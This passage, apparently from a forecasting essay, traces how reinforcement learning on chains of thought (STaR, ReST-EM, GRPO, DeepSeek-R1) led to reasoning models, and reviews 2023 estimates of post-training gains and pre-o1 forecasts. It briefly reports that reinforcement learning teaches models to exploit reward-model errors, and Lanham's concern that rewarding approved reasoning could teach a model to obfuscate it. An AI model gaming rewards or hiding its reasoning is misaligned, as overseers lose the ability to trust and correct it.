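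The GSM8K score was easy to overlook, since PaLM would soon solve 56.9% of those problems with prompting alone. Zelikman and colleagues expected the method to work better with a stronger model. They also found that it required a minimum level of ability, because GPT-2 could not get the loop started even on arithmetic. By the end of 2022 there was some evidence that they were right about stronger models. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used outcome-based training, a similar loop, on a much larger model and raised its single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K by about 18 points.

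### Why keeping the correct answers is reinforcement learning

Suppose that a model writes rationale *r* with probability *p*(*r*), and that the reward *R*(*r*) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is

J = Σ p(r) × R(r),

where the sum covers every possible rationale. To increase *J*, training follows its gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that raises it fastest. Because the gradient of *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*,

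∇J = Σ p(r) × R(r) × ∇log p(r).

Because each term is weighted by *p*(*r*), the sum is an average over rationales the model writes itself, so a program can estimate it by sampling. Wrong rationales have a reward of 0 and contribute nothing. Each correct one contributes ∇log *p*(*r*), the same change that ordinary training makes to teach a model to reproduce a text. Discarding the wrong rationales and training on the rest is therefore a form of reinforcement learning with an outcome reward.

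STaR only approximates this. It uses the model's most likely rationale for each question instead of a random sample, and it makes many updates before collecting new rationales. Zelikman and colleagues published the derivation and recommended further study of the link. So in March 2022 an outsider could read two equations relating training on a model's own correct chains of thought to reinforcement learning.

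In a made-up example, a model faces 100 similar problems and uses one of three approaches on each. Careful counting gives the right answer 90% of the time, a shortcut 30% and guessing 10%. At first the model counts carefully on 20 problems, uses the shortcut on 50 and guesses on 30, so it gets 18 + 15 + 3 = 36 right. If fine-tuning on the 36 rationales that led to correct answers makes the model copy their mix of approaches, it will count carefully 18/36 = 50% of the time in the next round, up from 20%.

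| Round | Careful counting | Shortcut | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 50% | 30% | 36% |
| After one round | 50% | 42% | 8% | 58% |
| After two rounds | 77% | 21% | 1% | 76% |

The model comes to use careful counting more often without explicit instruction to do so. Accuracy approaches 90% but can't pass it, because the loop only changes how often the model uses approaches it already has. If a fourth approach always worked but the model never tried it, the loop would never reinforce it. The training data also includes the three lucky guesses, and such guesses are more common on questions with few possible answers. Hints can add some of the 64 failed problems to the training data, but the resulting rationales may merely justify an answer the model was given.

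### More samples and larger models

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tested a simplified loop at Google DeepMind in December 2023. They called it ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. In the first, they weight each of the model's solutions by its reward, so the target probability of a solution *y* is

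q(y) ∝ R(y) × p(y).

With rewards of 0 and 1, this keeps the correct solutions in their existing proportions, as in the example above. The second step fine-tunes the original model to match *q*.

"Beyond Human Data" sampled 32 solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset and 64 to each problem in APPS, a set of programming tasks, whereas STaR sampled one rationale per question. It kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. It also dropped STaR's hints, which in early tests had produced many more solutions with correct answers but wrong reasoning.

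ReST-EM raised accuracy on MATH by 5.9 points for a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 and by 6.3 points for the largest. Training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on solutions written by people, even with only one solution per problem in both cases. Repeating the loop also helped a little. The largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions.

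Most of the improvement on MATH came in the first round, and on APPS the second round made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspected that the model was overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of those problems instead of skills that carry over to new ones. The training sets had only 7,500 problems for MATH and 2,342 for APPS.

At the end of 2023, a careful reader would have known of a method very close to o1's, and that it typically added a few points before leveling off. That reader could reasonably have expected larger gains from larger sets of problems, but little in the published results suggested a jump like the one from 9% to 74% on the AIME.

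### Two extensions in early 2024

All these methods need questions with known answers. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove that requirement by training on ordinary web pages. After every token of a page, the model writes a short hidden thought and then predicts the text that follows. Training rewards thoughts that make the real continuation more probable than the other thoughts sampled at the same point do.

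Quiet-STaR trained the open model Mistral 7B to write a thought after every token, mostly on mathematical web pages. Without training on the test questions, the model's accuracy at answering directly rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Longer thoughts helped more. Training on more general web text produced smaller gains, to 8.1% on GSM8K and 42.6% on CommonsenseQA. In several runs performance eventually got worse, perhaps because training didn't target those tests and the thoughts came to serve other purposes. Writing so many thoughts also takes a lot of computation. The results were some of the best evidence before o1 that models could learn to reason broadly, since they suggested that a model could learn without an answer key, but the effect was small.

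The more influential paper was *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is likely to turn out. GRPO saves that expense by comparing several answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

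Five of the 16 attempts at the counting question at the start were correct. The average reward is 0.31 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.48 and each wrong one −0.67. Training makes every token in an attempt more or less probable in proportion to these numbers. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87, so rare successes count for more. If all 16 had been wrong, the model would have had nothing to learn from. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalizes it for drifting from a reference copy.

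Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions, GRPO raised accuracy from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. In tests with a smaller model, sampling from the latest version of the model beat sampling only from the initial one, and penalizing bad answers as well as rewarding good ones worked better still. Grading each step worked better than grading only the whole answer, which was further evidence against the simple rewards that DeepSeek later used. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the experiment could not have shown the benefits of very long chains of thought. Havrilla and colleagues published a comparison of similar methods around the same time, and its results were discouraging.

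### The recipe for R1-Zero

In January 2025, four months after o1's announcement, *DeepSeek-R1* gave the first full description of a recipe of this kind that produced results similar to o1's. For the simplest version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek did not fine-tune the model on worked solutions. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each inside its own pair of tags.

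A program rewarded the model separately for correct answers and for using the tags properly. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models because it had found that large-scale reinforcement learning teaches a model to exploit their errors. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. After 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts, single-attempt accuracy on the AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Choosing the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%.

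The chains of thought grew longer throughout training. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek attributes the longer chains solely to the model's own adaptation, but the researchers also gave it more room. After 8,200 updates, they doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

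R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek made the released model, R1, by adding several thousand example conversations, more fine-tuning and a second stage of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, so nearly all of the improvement in mathematics came from the simple loop.

### What STaR lacked

STaR and R1-Zero both have a model write chains of thought and learn from the ones that reach the right answer.

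| | STaR on GSM8K (2022) | R1-Zero (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion in use |
| Attempts per question each time | One, plus one with a hint | 16 |
| Wrong attempts | Discarded | Made less probable |
| Collections of new attempts | 36 without hints, then 10 with them | About 650 |
| Training questions | 7,473 | About 208,000 |
| Length and style of reasoning | Imitates short worked examples | Up to 65,536 tokens, with no examples |

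The list omits the number of updates because STaR and R1-Zero differed less in this than one might expect. By its 30th round on GSM8K, STaR was making 7,912 updates per round, but it made them all on one fixed collection of rationales and then started again from the original model. R1-Zero collected new attempts after every 16 updates and kept improving the same model, so it was learning from its current mistakes.

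For a forecaster, the most important difference between STaR and o1 is probably the length of their chains of thought. When STaR's solutions to GSM8K problems differed from human-written ones in the number of calculations, they usually had fewer. Nothing in the 2022 results suggested that the same loop, on a larger scale, would teach a model to write for thousands of tokens and benefit from it. The rise in o1's accuracy with test-time compute depended on this ability.

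Nobody has established how much each difference contributed, and the starting model may matter for reasons besides its size. DeepSeek says its pretraining data contained a large amount of written reasoning, and that some of the web pages in it had many answers from OpenAI's models. The model could therefore already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to build on, and an equally large model from 2022 might have produced fewer. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that a large effort was likely to succeed. R1-Zero therefore shows that a simple recipe was enough by the end of 2024, but not that someone following it in 2022 would have succeeded.

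### New ability or better use of an old one?

In the counting example, the loop could only make the model choose better among approaches it already had. Researchers have debated since 2025 whether this is also true of real reasoning models.

The main evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct, also called coverage. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the finding by Yue and colleagues (2025) that started much of the argument: reasoning models do better with one attempt, but the base models they came from catch up when both get many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that training sometimes reduces the range of problems a model can solve.

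Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 2% of attempts and another in 0.5%. Training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from about 1% to 40%. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

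Before o1, the evidence was mixed on whether this kind of training gave models new abilities. *DeepSeekMath* found in early 2024 that reinforcement learning improved majority voting but not pass@k, and concluded that it seemed to make correct answers more common without improving the model's fundamental capabilities. Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM raised pass@k for every *k* they tried, though the gain was usually largest at one attempt. The results on the hardest inequalities in Polu and colleagues' experiment are better evidence of new ability, because a proof checker doesn't accept lucky guesses. But the original model had a limited number of attempts, so its score of zero doesn't prove it could never have succeeded.

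Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, which makes base models look more capable than they are. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a deeper objection, arguing that training a model on simple steps it can already do lets it build complex solutions that were absent before. If a base model gets each step of a 30-step proof right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a billion attempts, so the proof is practically out of reach even though each step is within the model's ability. If training raises the success rate to 90% per step, the model will complete the proof about once in 24 attempts.

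This doesn't help if the model never earns a reward along the way. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* explains that a model would learn most from problems just beyond its reach, but these provide no training signal because every attempt fails. The proposed remedy is a curriculum, as in Polu and colleagues' work four years earlier. On this view, whether training adds ability depends partly on the choice of problems, so Yue and colleagues may be right about standard training, but the limit they found may not be permanent.

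Whether reinforcement learning can create new ability affects how much a forecaster could have foreseen by 2023. If it can, the models of the time gave only a lower bound on what it might achieve. A forecaster would then have had to extrapolate from Go, where the loop had gone from random to superhuman play in days, or from mathematics, where it had added about six points. Those gains differ so much in size that neither would have been much of a guide.

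If the training mostly draws out abilities the model already has, much of o1's ability was measurable in advance. In mid-2022, the share of MATH problems for which Minerva produced at least one sound solution was about 25 percentage points higher than the share it got right by voting. Anyone could have used that difference to estimate roughly what the same model might gain from better training. Singh and colleagues came close to making this point when they wrote that ReST-EM might not close the gap between a model's success rate with one attempt and with many, and recommended research on reducing it.

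## The 2023 estimates of gains available after training

In 2023, researchers began to estimate how much techniques such as voting, verifiers and written reasoning steps could improve a language model after training. Their estimates suggested that models like GPT-4 had a lot of unused ability, and that developers could unlock much of it for a small fraction of the cost of training a larger model. A forecaster who accepted these estimates had reason to expect large improvements without a much bigger training run.

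### Trading one kind of compute for the other

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, Epoch AI, July 28, 2023) covers five techniques that let a developer use more compute in training and less in inference, or the reverse. Training a small model on more text than usual and pruning (removing parameters that contribute little) both reduce the compute needed for each answer. Tree search in games, repeated sampling and chain of thought increase it, but they can let a model with less training match a better-trained one.

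Epoch AI later reprinted the estimated limits of each trade, which come to these multiples:

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Pruning | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
| Tree search in games | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
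| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

As a rule of thumb, each technique reduces one kind of compute by about one order of magnitude and increases the other by somewhat more than one. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that AlphaCode needed about 30 times as much test-time compute to replace a tenfold increase in training compute, twice the multiple that Jones found in Hex.

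Combining techniques could save two to three orders of magnitude of training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining more than two techniques would rarely help, because techniques that work in the same way interfere with each other. For example, pruning and training a smaller model both reduce the number of parameters. But even two orders of magnitude was roughly the difference in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They concluded that, for some tasks, GPT-4 with enough test-time compute could perform like a model larger than any that existed at the time.

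They also explained why nobody had seen such a system. A company with millions of users has a strong incentive to keep each answer cheap, so GPT-4 probably used little test-time compute. They expected companies to reserve the stronger, more expensive versions for internal use or a few customers. They were partly wrong, because OpenAI released o1-preview to the public.

The trade could go much further where a program can check answers with little compute and wrong attempts do no harm. A developer could then use a million times as much test-time compute in place of a thousandfold increase in training compute. This is inefficient, since replacing each tenfold increase in training takes a hundredfold increase at test time, but even a million times the compute GPT-3 uses to produce a token is only a millionth of what its training took.

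Villalobos and Atkinson cautioned that they expected few economically relevant tasks to have easily checked solutions, because easy checking generally requires a concrete goal in a formal system. They named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. They also could not estimate a tradeoff for chain of thought, because a model either used it or didn't.

Reasoning models got around both problems. Reinforcement learning produced chains of thought that kept improving as they grew longer, so the amount of thinking became adjustable. Answers also had to be checked during training rather than during use. DeepSeek needed questions with checkable answers to train R1-Zero, but a user can ask the finished model a question that no program can check. The opportunity had looked so narrow to Villalobos and Atkinson because they considered only checks made while the model was in use.

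A reader in 2023 could have used the rule of thumb to estimate that making chain of thought adjustable would bring a gain equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. However, the analysis gave no reason to think that anyone was about to manage it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

In December 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed a wider range of post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its main training run at small extra cost. Comparing them was difficult because ten points on one test may represent much more progress than ten points on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, in four steps:

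1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute *C*.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the score again.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that the same kind of model would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

In Wei and colleagues' results on GSM8K, for example, using a chain of thought raised the score of the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM from 9.6% to 29.9%. The 540-billion-parameter version scored 17.9% without one. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much compute (540/62). The compute-equivalent gain from chain of thought is therefore at least about 9.

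It is much harder to say how far above 9 the true figure is. Nine times as much compute added 8.3 points. If every ninefold increase added that much, a gain of 20.3 points would take about 200 times as much compute. But Davidson and colleagues found that such extrapolations could give absurd results. On the MATH benchmark, extrapolating for Minerva's combination of mathematical training and voting gave a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times as much training compute. For most techniques they gave only a lower bound.

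They sorted the techniques into five families. The table gives one example from each, with the one-time compute it requires as a share of the original training compute.

| Family | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
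| Prompting | Chain of thought | over 9 on several tests | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding (a program that organizes the model's work) | LATS, which searches through possible actions | over 10 on programming | none | 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 | over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Training on programming puzzles the model wrote and solved | over 22 on programming | 0.04% | unchanged |

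Epoch AI's summary of the survey puts the typical gain at 5 to 20 times, for less than 1% of the cost of training. Its text gives a range of 5 to 30 times.

The programming puzzles are the closest precedent for o1's method. A model wrote puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter ran the solutions, and the model trained on the ones that worked. This improved a 125-million-parameter model more than making it 22 times larger would have. But the test allowed 100 attempts per problem, and the original model had no special training in programming, so a stronger model would have gained less. Davidson and colleagues also mentioned a study in which a model improved by training on its own chains of thought. Their survey thus included the main elements of o1, but they did not suggest that combining them would matter more than teaching a model to use a calculator.

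The estimates had serious weaknesses. When Davidson and colleagues measured chain of thought again on newer models from Anthropic, they found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven tests. An eighth gave no meaningful result because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. Most of these tests involved less mathematics than the earlier ones. The largest PaLM had also trained on too little text for its size, which made a larger model look less useful and chain of thought look better by comparison. A reader could therefore have defended almost any figure from 1.2 to 200 for chain of thought, the technique most relevant to o1.

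The exchange rate between training and test-time compute was just as sensitive to the choice of models. An AlphaCode model with about 300 million parameters and a million attempts per problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 attempts. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Each attempt by the smaller model uses much less compute, so a thousand times as many attempts required only about 33 times as much test-time compute. Sampling looks several times more efficient in this comparison than in Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate, which also came from AlphaCode.

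Researchers also tend to test a new technique where it works best. And a technique can have a high compute-equivalent gain on a particular test because extra training barely helps there, rather than because the technique is powerful.

### Agents and the sum of the gains

Much of the excitement in the spring of 2023 was about scaffolding. AutoGPT, the top trending project on GitHub that April, had GPT-4 divide a goal into subtasks, rank them, store them and carry them out in a loop. Other programs had GPT-4 explore the video game Minecraft or plan chemistry experiments. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't apply to most of this work, because a model without scaffolding can't do the tasks at all.

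The agents of 2023 were not very reliable. Davidson and colleagues describe a test of four agent designs that could generally find a password in a set of files but never completed harder tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. The agents did best where they could check their own work. In programming, LATS raised the score of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, from 48% to 87%, while published scores for GPT-4 without an agent ranged from 67% to 87%. These results gave reason to expect large gains from working longer on each problem, but people still wrote the procedure by hand, as in games.

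On March 8, 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos published *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, the most direct attempt to turn these estimates into a forecast. They first reduced each gain to a guess for an "average task," which for chain of thought was about 3. They then allowed for overlap between techniques. Showing a model solved examples had a gain of 26, so with chain of thought the total for prompting was

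26 × 3^0.5 = 45,

instead of the 78 they would get by multiplying the two gains. To combine the five families, they put the totals in order from largest to smallest and gave each one less weight than the last:

C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13.

Their family totals for late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which makes the overall gain about 45,000. This is hard to believe, because it would mean that cheap techniques had been worth hundreds of times more than the increase in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

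The rate of growth is more useful than the total. Lifland and colleagues estimated it at about tenfold per year, or between 4 and 40 times per year under other reasonable assumptions about overlap. They asked readers not to take the rate too seriously, since many of the inputs were guesses and future techniques might not resemble past ones. Extending the trend from the end of 2023 to o1's announcement gives another factor of about 5, with a range of roughly 3 to 13.

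They also suggested that gains might be unusually large in areas where bigger models had helped little, such as mathematics, advanced expertise and long-range planning, so the forecast might need a "long right tail," meaning some probability of gains far above the average. Six months later, o1 made its largest gains in mathematics, one of the areas they had named. But they didn't estimate how likely such large gains were, or name a technique that might produce them.

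### "Unhobbling"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*), 100 days before OpenAI announced o1. The essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, argued that obvious handicaps kept models from fully using their impressive abilities. Aschenbrenner called removing these handicaps "unhobbling." His examples included chain of thought, tools, scaffolding and training models to follow instructions. The chapter cited Epoch AI's range of 5 to 30 times as evidence of how much such changes could achieve.

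One remaining handicap was that models couldn't reason at length. Aschenbrenner estimated that GPT-4 could use only a few hundred tokens coherently on a problem, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. Tens of thousands of tokens would be like half a workday, and millions like several months. Models could already read very long texts, but they went off track or got stuck when writing long ones.

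Aschenbrenner proposed a solution close to what OpenAI announced that September: "Perhaps a small amount of RL helps a model learn to error correct." He thought reinforcement learning (RL) might also teach models to plan and to search over possible solutions. The model would already have most of the necessary abilities and would only need to learn to combine them.

Aschenbrenner estimated the size of the gain from the trade-off between training and test-time compute that Jones had found in Hex. If the same trade-off held for language models, using 10,000 times as much test-time compute might help as much as increasing training compute a thousandfold, somewhat more than the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner offered this only as a possibility, and his forecasts covered the period to the end of 2027, so he didn't predict a reasoning model within months.

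Aschenbrenner's chapter still described the direction and the method remarkably well. But it came too late to show what someone could have known at the end of 2023. He had also worked at OpenAI. The published evidence in the chapter was available to anyone, but an outsider might not have known which of many possible improvements to emphasize.

### What later measurements found

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores and training compute of OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used the curve to calculate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, the estimate was about nine times what GPT-4o had used. Across three mathematics and science tests and several models from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with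 a central value of about 10.

This estimate is well within the range that Davidson and colleagues found for earlier techniques. It also matches the rule of thumb from July 2023 and falls inside the range obtained by extending Lifland and colleagues' trend. The agreement may be partly luck, because all these estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI had few models to work with and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. It also left other improvements in training methods out of its curve, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small.

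For the Anthropic models, Epoch AI attributed about half of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to the training and half to longer thinking. Ord had attributed a larger share to longer thinking. Even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so Epoch AI may have counted some extra test-time compute as training, which could explain part of the disagreement.

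Epoch AI's figures also imply how much extra thinking it takes to replace extra training. If the total gain was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training, and longer thinking provided half of it on a logarithmic scale, then longer thinking was equivalent to about a threefold increase. It made answers 10 to 20 times longer. At that rate, replacing a tenfold increase in training would take 100 to 400 times as much thinking, far more than in Hex.

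Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found a much better rate in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a fellowship project with the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The study compared groups of models with different amounts of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the group with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens, and the group with ten times as much needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

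The corrected figure is almost the same as Jones's 15. But Jones counted operations, not tokens, and models with less training are usually smaller, so each token takes fewer operations. Another of Villalobos and Atkinson's rules of thumb is that the compute needed to run a model once grows with the square root of its training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute would use about a third as much compute per token, so generating 14 times as many tokens would take only four or five times as much compute. The comparison also covers only one score on one test, and the groups contain models of different ages and designs.

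So published measurements of the exchange rate for language models range from about 5 to 400, and none is reliable enough to replace Jones's figure. The evidence for the limits of the trade is better. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off as models used more tokens in every period studied, and that models with more training scored higher with any given number of tokens. Hex programs had shown the same pattern.

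The prediction about tasks that are easy to check has also held up fairly well. In Bradley Brown and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt often kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude, though Villalobos and Atkinson had expected six. But they seem to have underestimated the value of such tasks, since programming is easy to check and, as Epoch AI points out, economically valuable.

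### Did many modest gains predict a large one?

o1's gain wasn't unusually large when measured as an equivalent increase in training compute. Since 2021, researchers had found several techniques a year that each matched the effect of at least a fivefold increase, so a forecaster at the end of 2023 could reasonably have expected another within nine months. Such a gain could also raise test scores sharply, as when a ninefold gain took accuracy on GPQA Diamond from about 50% to 77%.

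The argument is weaker than it looks, because most of the earlier gains were measured against a model with few or no other enhancements, whereas GPT-4o had already learned to follow instructions and write out its steps. If all these techniques drew on the same limited stock of unused ability, each new one would have added less than the last, and o1's training might have added very little. There were few data on combined techniques. Lifland and colleagues estimated that two agent methods with separate gains of 4 and 400 had a combined gain of about 1,850 on questions that require several facts. That is slightly more than 1,600, the product of the separate gains, but they had calculated all three figures from a trend between just two models.

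Earlier techniques were also mostly narrow. For example, a calculator helps with arithmetic, and a mathematics verifier helps with mathematics. Reasoning helped more widely. Epoch AI found essentially no benefit from it on only about 10% of the tests it examined, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. These tests favor questions with definite answers, so the results probably overstate how widely reasoning helps, but a forecaster using the 2023 surveys would still have expected a narrower improvement than the one that occurred.

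These surveys appeared too late to help a forecaster at the end of 2022, although most of the techniques they covered were already public. By the end of 2023, they supported a forecast that some cheap technique would soon improve models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, and that models had room to use far more test-time compute. They gave no reason to expect reinforcement learning on chains of thought rather than better agents, tools or verifiers. They also treated each technique as a one-time multiplier, so a forecaster could have got the size of o1's first gain about right without expecting accuracy to keep rising as OpenAI used more compute to train the model to reason and to let it think.

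## What people predicted in writing before o1

Before September 2024, a few people wrote about how language models might use more time to think. Some made predictions, while others only suggested ideas worth trying. Nye and colleagues, for example, proposed reinforcement learning on scratchpads in 2021 but did not predict that anyone would try it or how well it would work.

### A scenario from August 2021

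The best-known of these texts is *What 2026 looks like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo posted on August 6, 2021. He was then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk and only later worked at OpenAI. He wrote a story about 2022, took it as given, wrote the most plausible continuation he could for 2023, and repeated this for each year to 2026. At the time, GPT-3 was a year old, and the papers on scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting had not come out.

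In Kokotajlo's story, models grow until 2023, when the largest cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Companies combine prompted models into what he calls bureaucracies. A shopping assistant, for example, might pass a request for a USB stick to a smaller component that compares prices.

Kokotajlo compares one pass through the network to a snap judgment. In his scenario, some of the bureaucracies get around this limit by 2024 by writing a stream of text in which each pass leaves "notes-to-self" for the next. The results are disappointing even with fine-tuning, because the models drift off task and into gibberish. In 2025 bigger models go out of fashion, and "what's cool is making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs," before they answer. Developers also build a large pretrained model into a bigger system and train the whole thing by reinforcement learning to play Diplomacy.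 A year later the same technology produces assistants that do serious economic work.

Kokotajlo predicted the right direction without drawing on any of the main papers on written reasoning. He was partly right about the method. His story includes reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model, but the models train on a board game and reason within a structure that experts design. o1 reasoned in a single chain of thought that training had shaped.

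Kokotajlo's date was slightly late. o1 came out in the year he expected notes-to-self to disappoint, a few months before he expected running models longer to become popular. That is a small error for a forecast made three years ahead, but his date still falls after the September 2024 deadline. He also correctly predicted that very large models would come first and longer thinking afterward. Brown argued in the 2025 Latent Space interview that reasoning models could only have come after GPT-4. Kokotajlo didn't estimate how much the extra thinking would improve the answers.

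### Grading the scenario

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scored 35 claims from the entries for 2022 to 2024:

| Grade | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly correct | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The published totals for the partly correct and incorrect claims are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. By the yearly figures, Kokotajlo was completely right on 54% of the claims, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. This is impressive for a story he expected to diverge from reality quickly.

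The scores are rough because one person assigned them in about an hour, mostly by intuition. That grader was especially impressed by Kokotajlo's prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the scenario with Kokotajlo and counted the same prediction as a miss, because companies did train some bigger models that year. The grading stops at 2024, so it leaves out the passage about running models longer. The scores show that Kokotajlo was good at forecasting AI, but they don't directly test what he wrote about reasoning.

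Kokotajlo told Collier that he just kept asking what the "obvious next step" was. Once a model can predict text, a developer can turn it into a chatbot by training it to write text. The next step is to train it to write a lot of text, so that it gradually works toward a better answer. After that, several models can call on one another and review each other's work. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years and was "totally wrong" that models would be trained on games. Companies instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research problems.

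This account is a little tidier than the original. In the 2021 version, some bureaucracies tried notes-to-self without much success, whereas in the 2026 version notes-to-self are a separate, successful stage that comes before bureaucracies. Still, the argument needed no experiments or inside information, so another outsider could have made it in 2021. A reader would have had a much harder time knowing that this scenario deserved more trust than others.

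### Two forecasts of how models would reason

Tamera Lanham and Fabien Roger both wanted to know whether people could supervise a language model by reading its reasoning. That depended on whether future models would reason in writing, so each had to take a position on that question.

Lanham published a research proposal in August 2022, shortly after Minerva's results on the MATH benchmark. She assumed that written reasoning would remain a standard way to get better answers. In a later interview she described this as a bet on the "default world" and said that some other technique might let models think for varying amounts of time without producing readable text. She also suggested building models with fewer layers, so that they would depend more on their written steps.

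Lanham treated reinforcement learning mainly as a risk. She wrote that a developer could reward a model when people approved of its reasoning, but that this might teach the model to obfuscate. OpenAI later gave a similar reason for not training o1's chain of thought to look acceptable. Lanham anticipated this constraint on training reasoning models, but not that the training would make their reasoning much better.

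One reader of the proposal expected that if a developer rewarded correct conclusions instead, the model's reasoning would drift away from human language, because the model would benefit from packing more information into each token. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way, did mix languages and become hard to read, but it also wrote far more tokens, which the comment had not predicted. Another reader thought that larger models trained without readable intermediate steps would do better in the long run. So even people with a special interest in written reasoning disagreed about whether it would last.

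Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that Pavel Izmailov, a member of Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages chains of thought that reflect a model's actual reasoning. It also describes a 2024 study, coauthored by Merrill, in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. Wei and colleagues had found in 2022 that dots did not help LaMDA, but they had only prompted the model to write them.

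Roger made a more explicit forecast, "Translucent Thoughts," in March 2023. Its three hypotheses were that the first systems able to automate all cognitive work would have language models at their core, that a single pass through such a model would be too short for the most demanding plans, and that the models would therefore solve complex tasks by writing in English. Roger put the probability that all three were true at around 20% if such systems arrived before 2030. The third hypothesis must be at least as likely as all three together, so under the same condition Roger's probability for written reasoning was at least about 20%.

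The forecast relied on the limit of roughly one sequential step per layer in a single pass. Roger estimated that the best number of layers grows only as

layers ∝ parameters^0.3.

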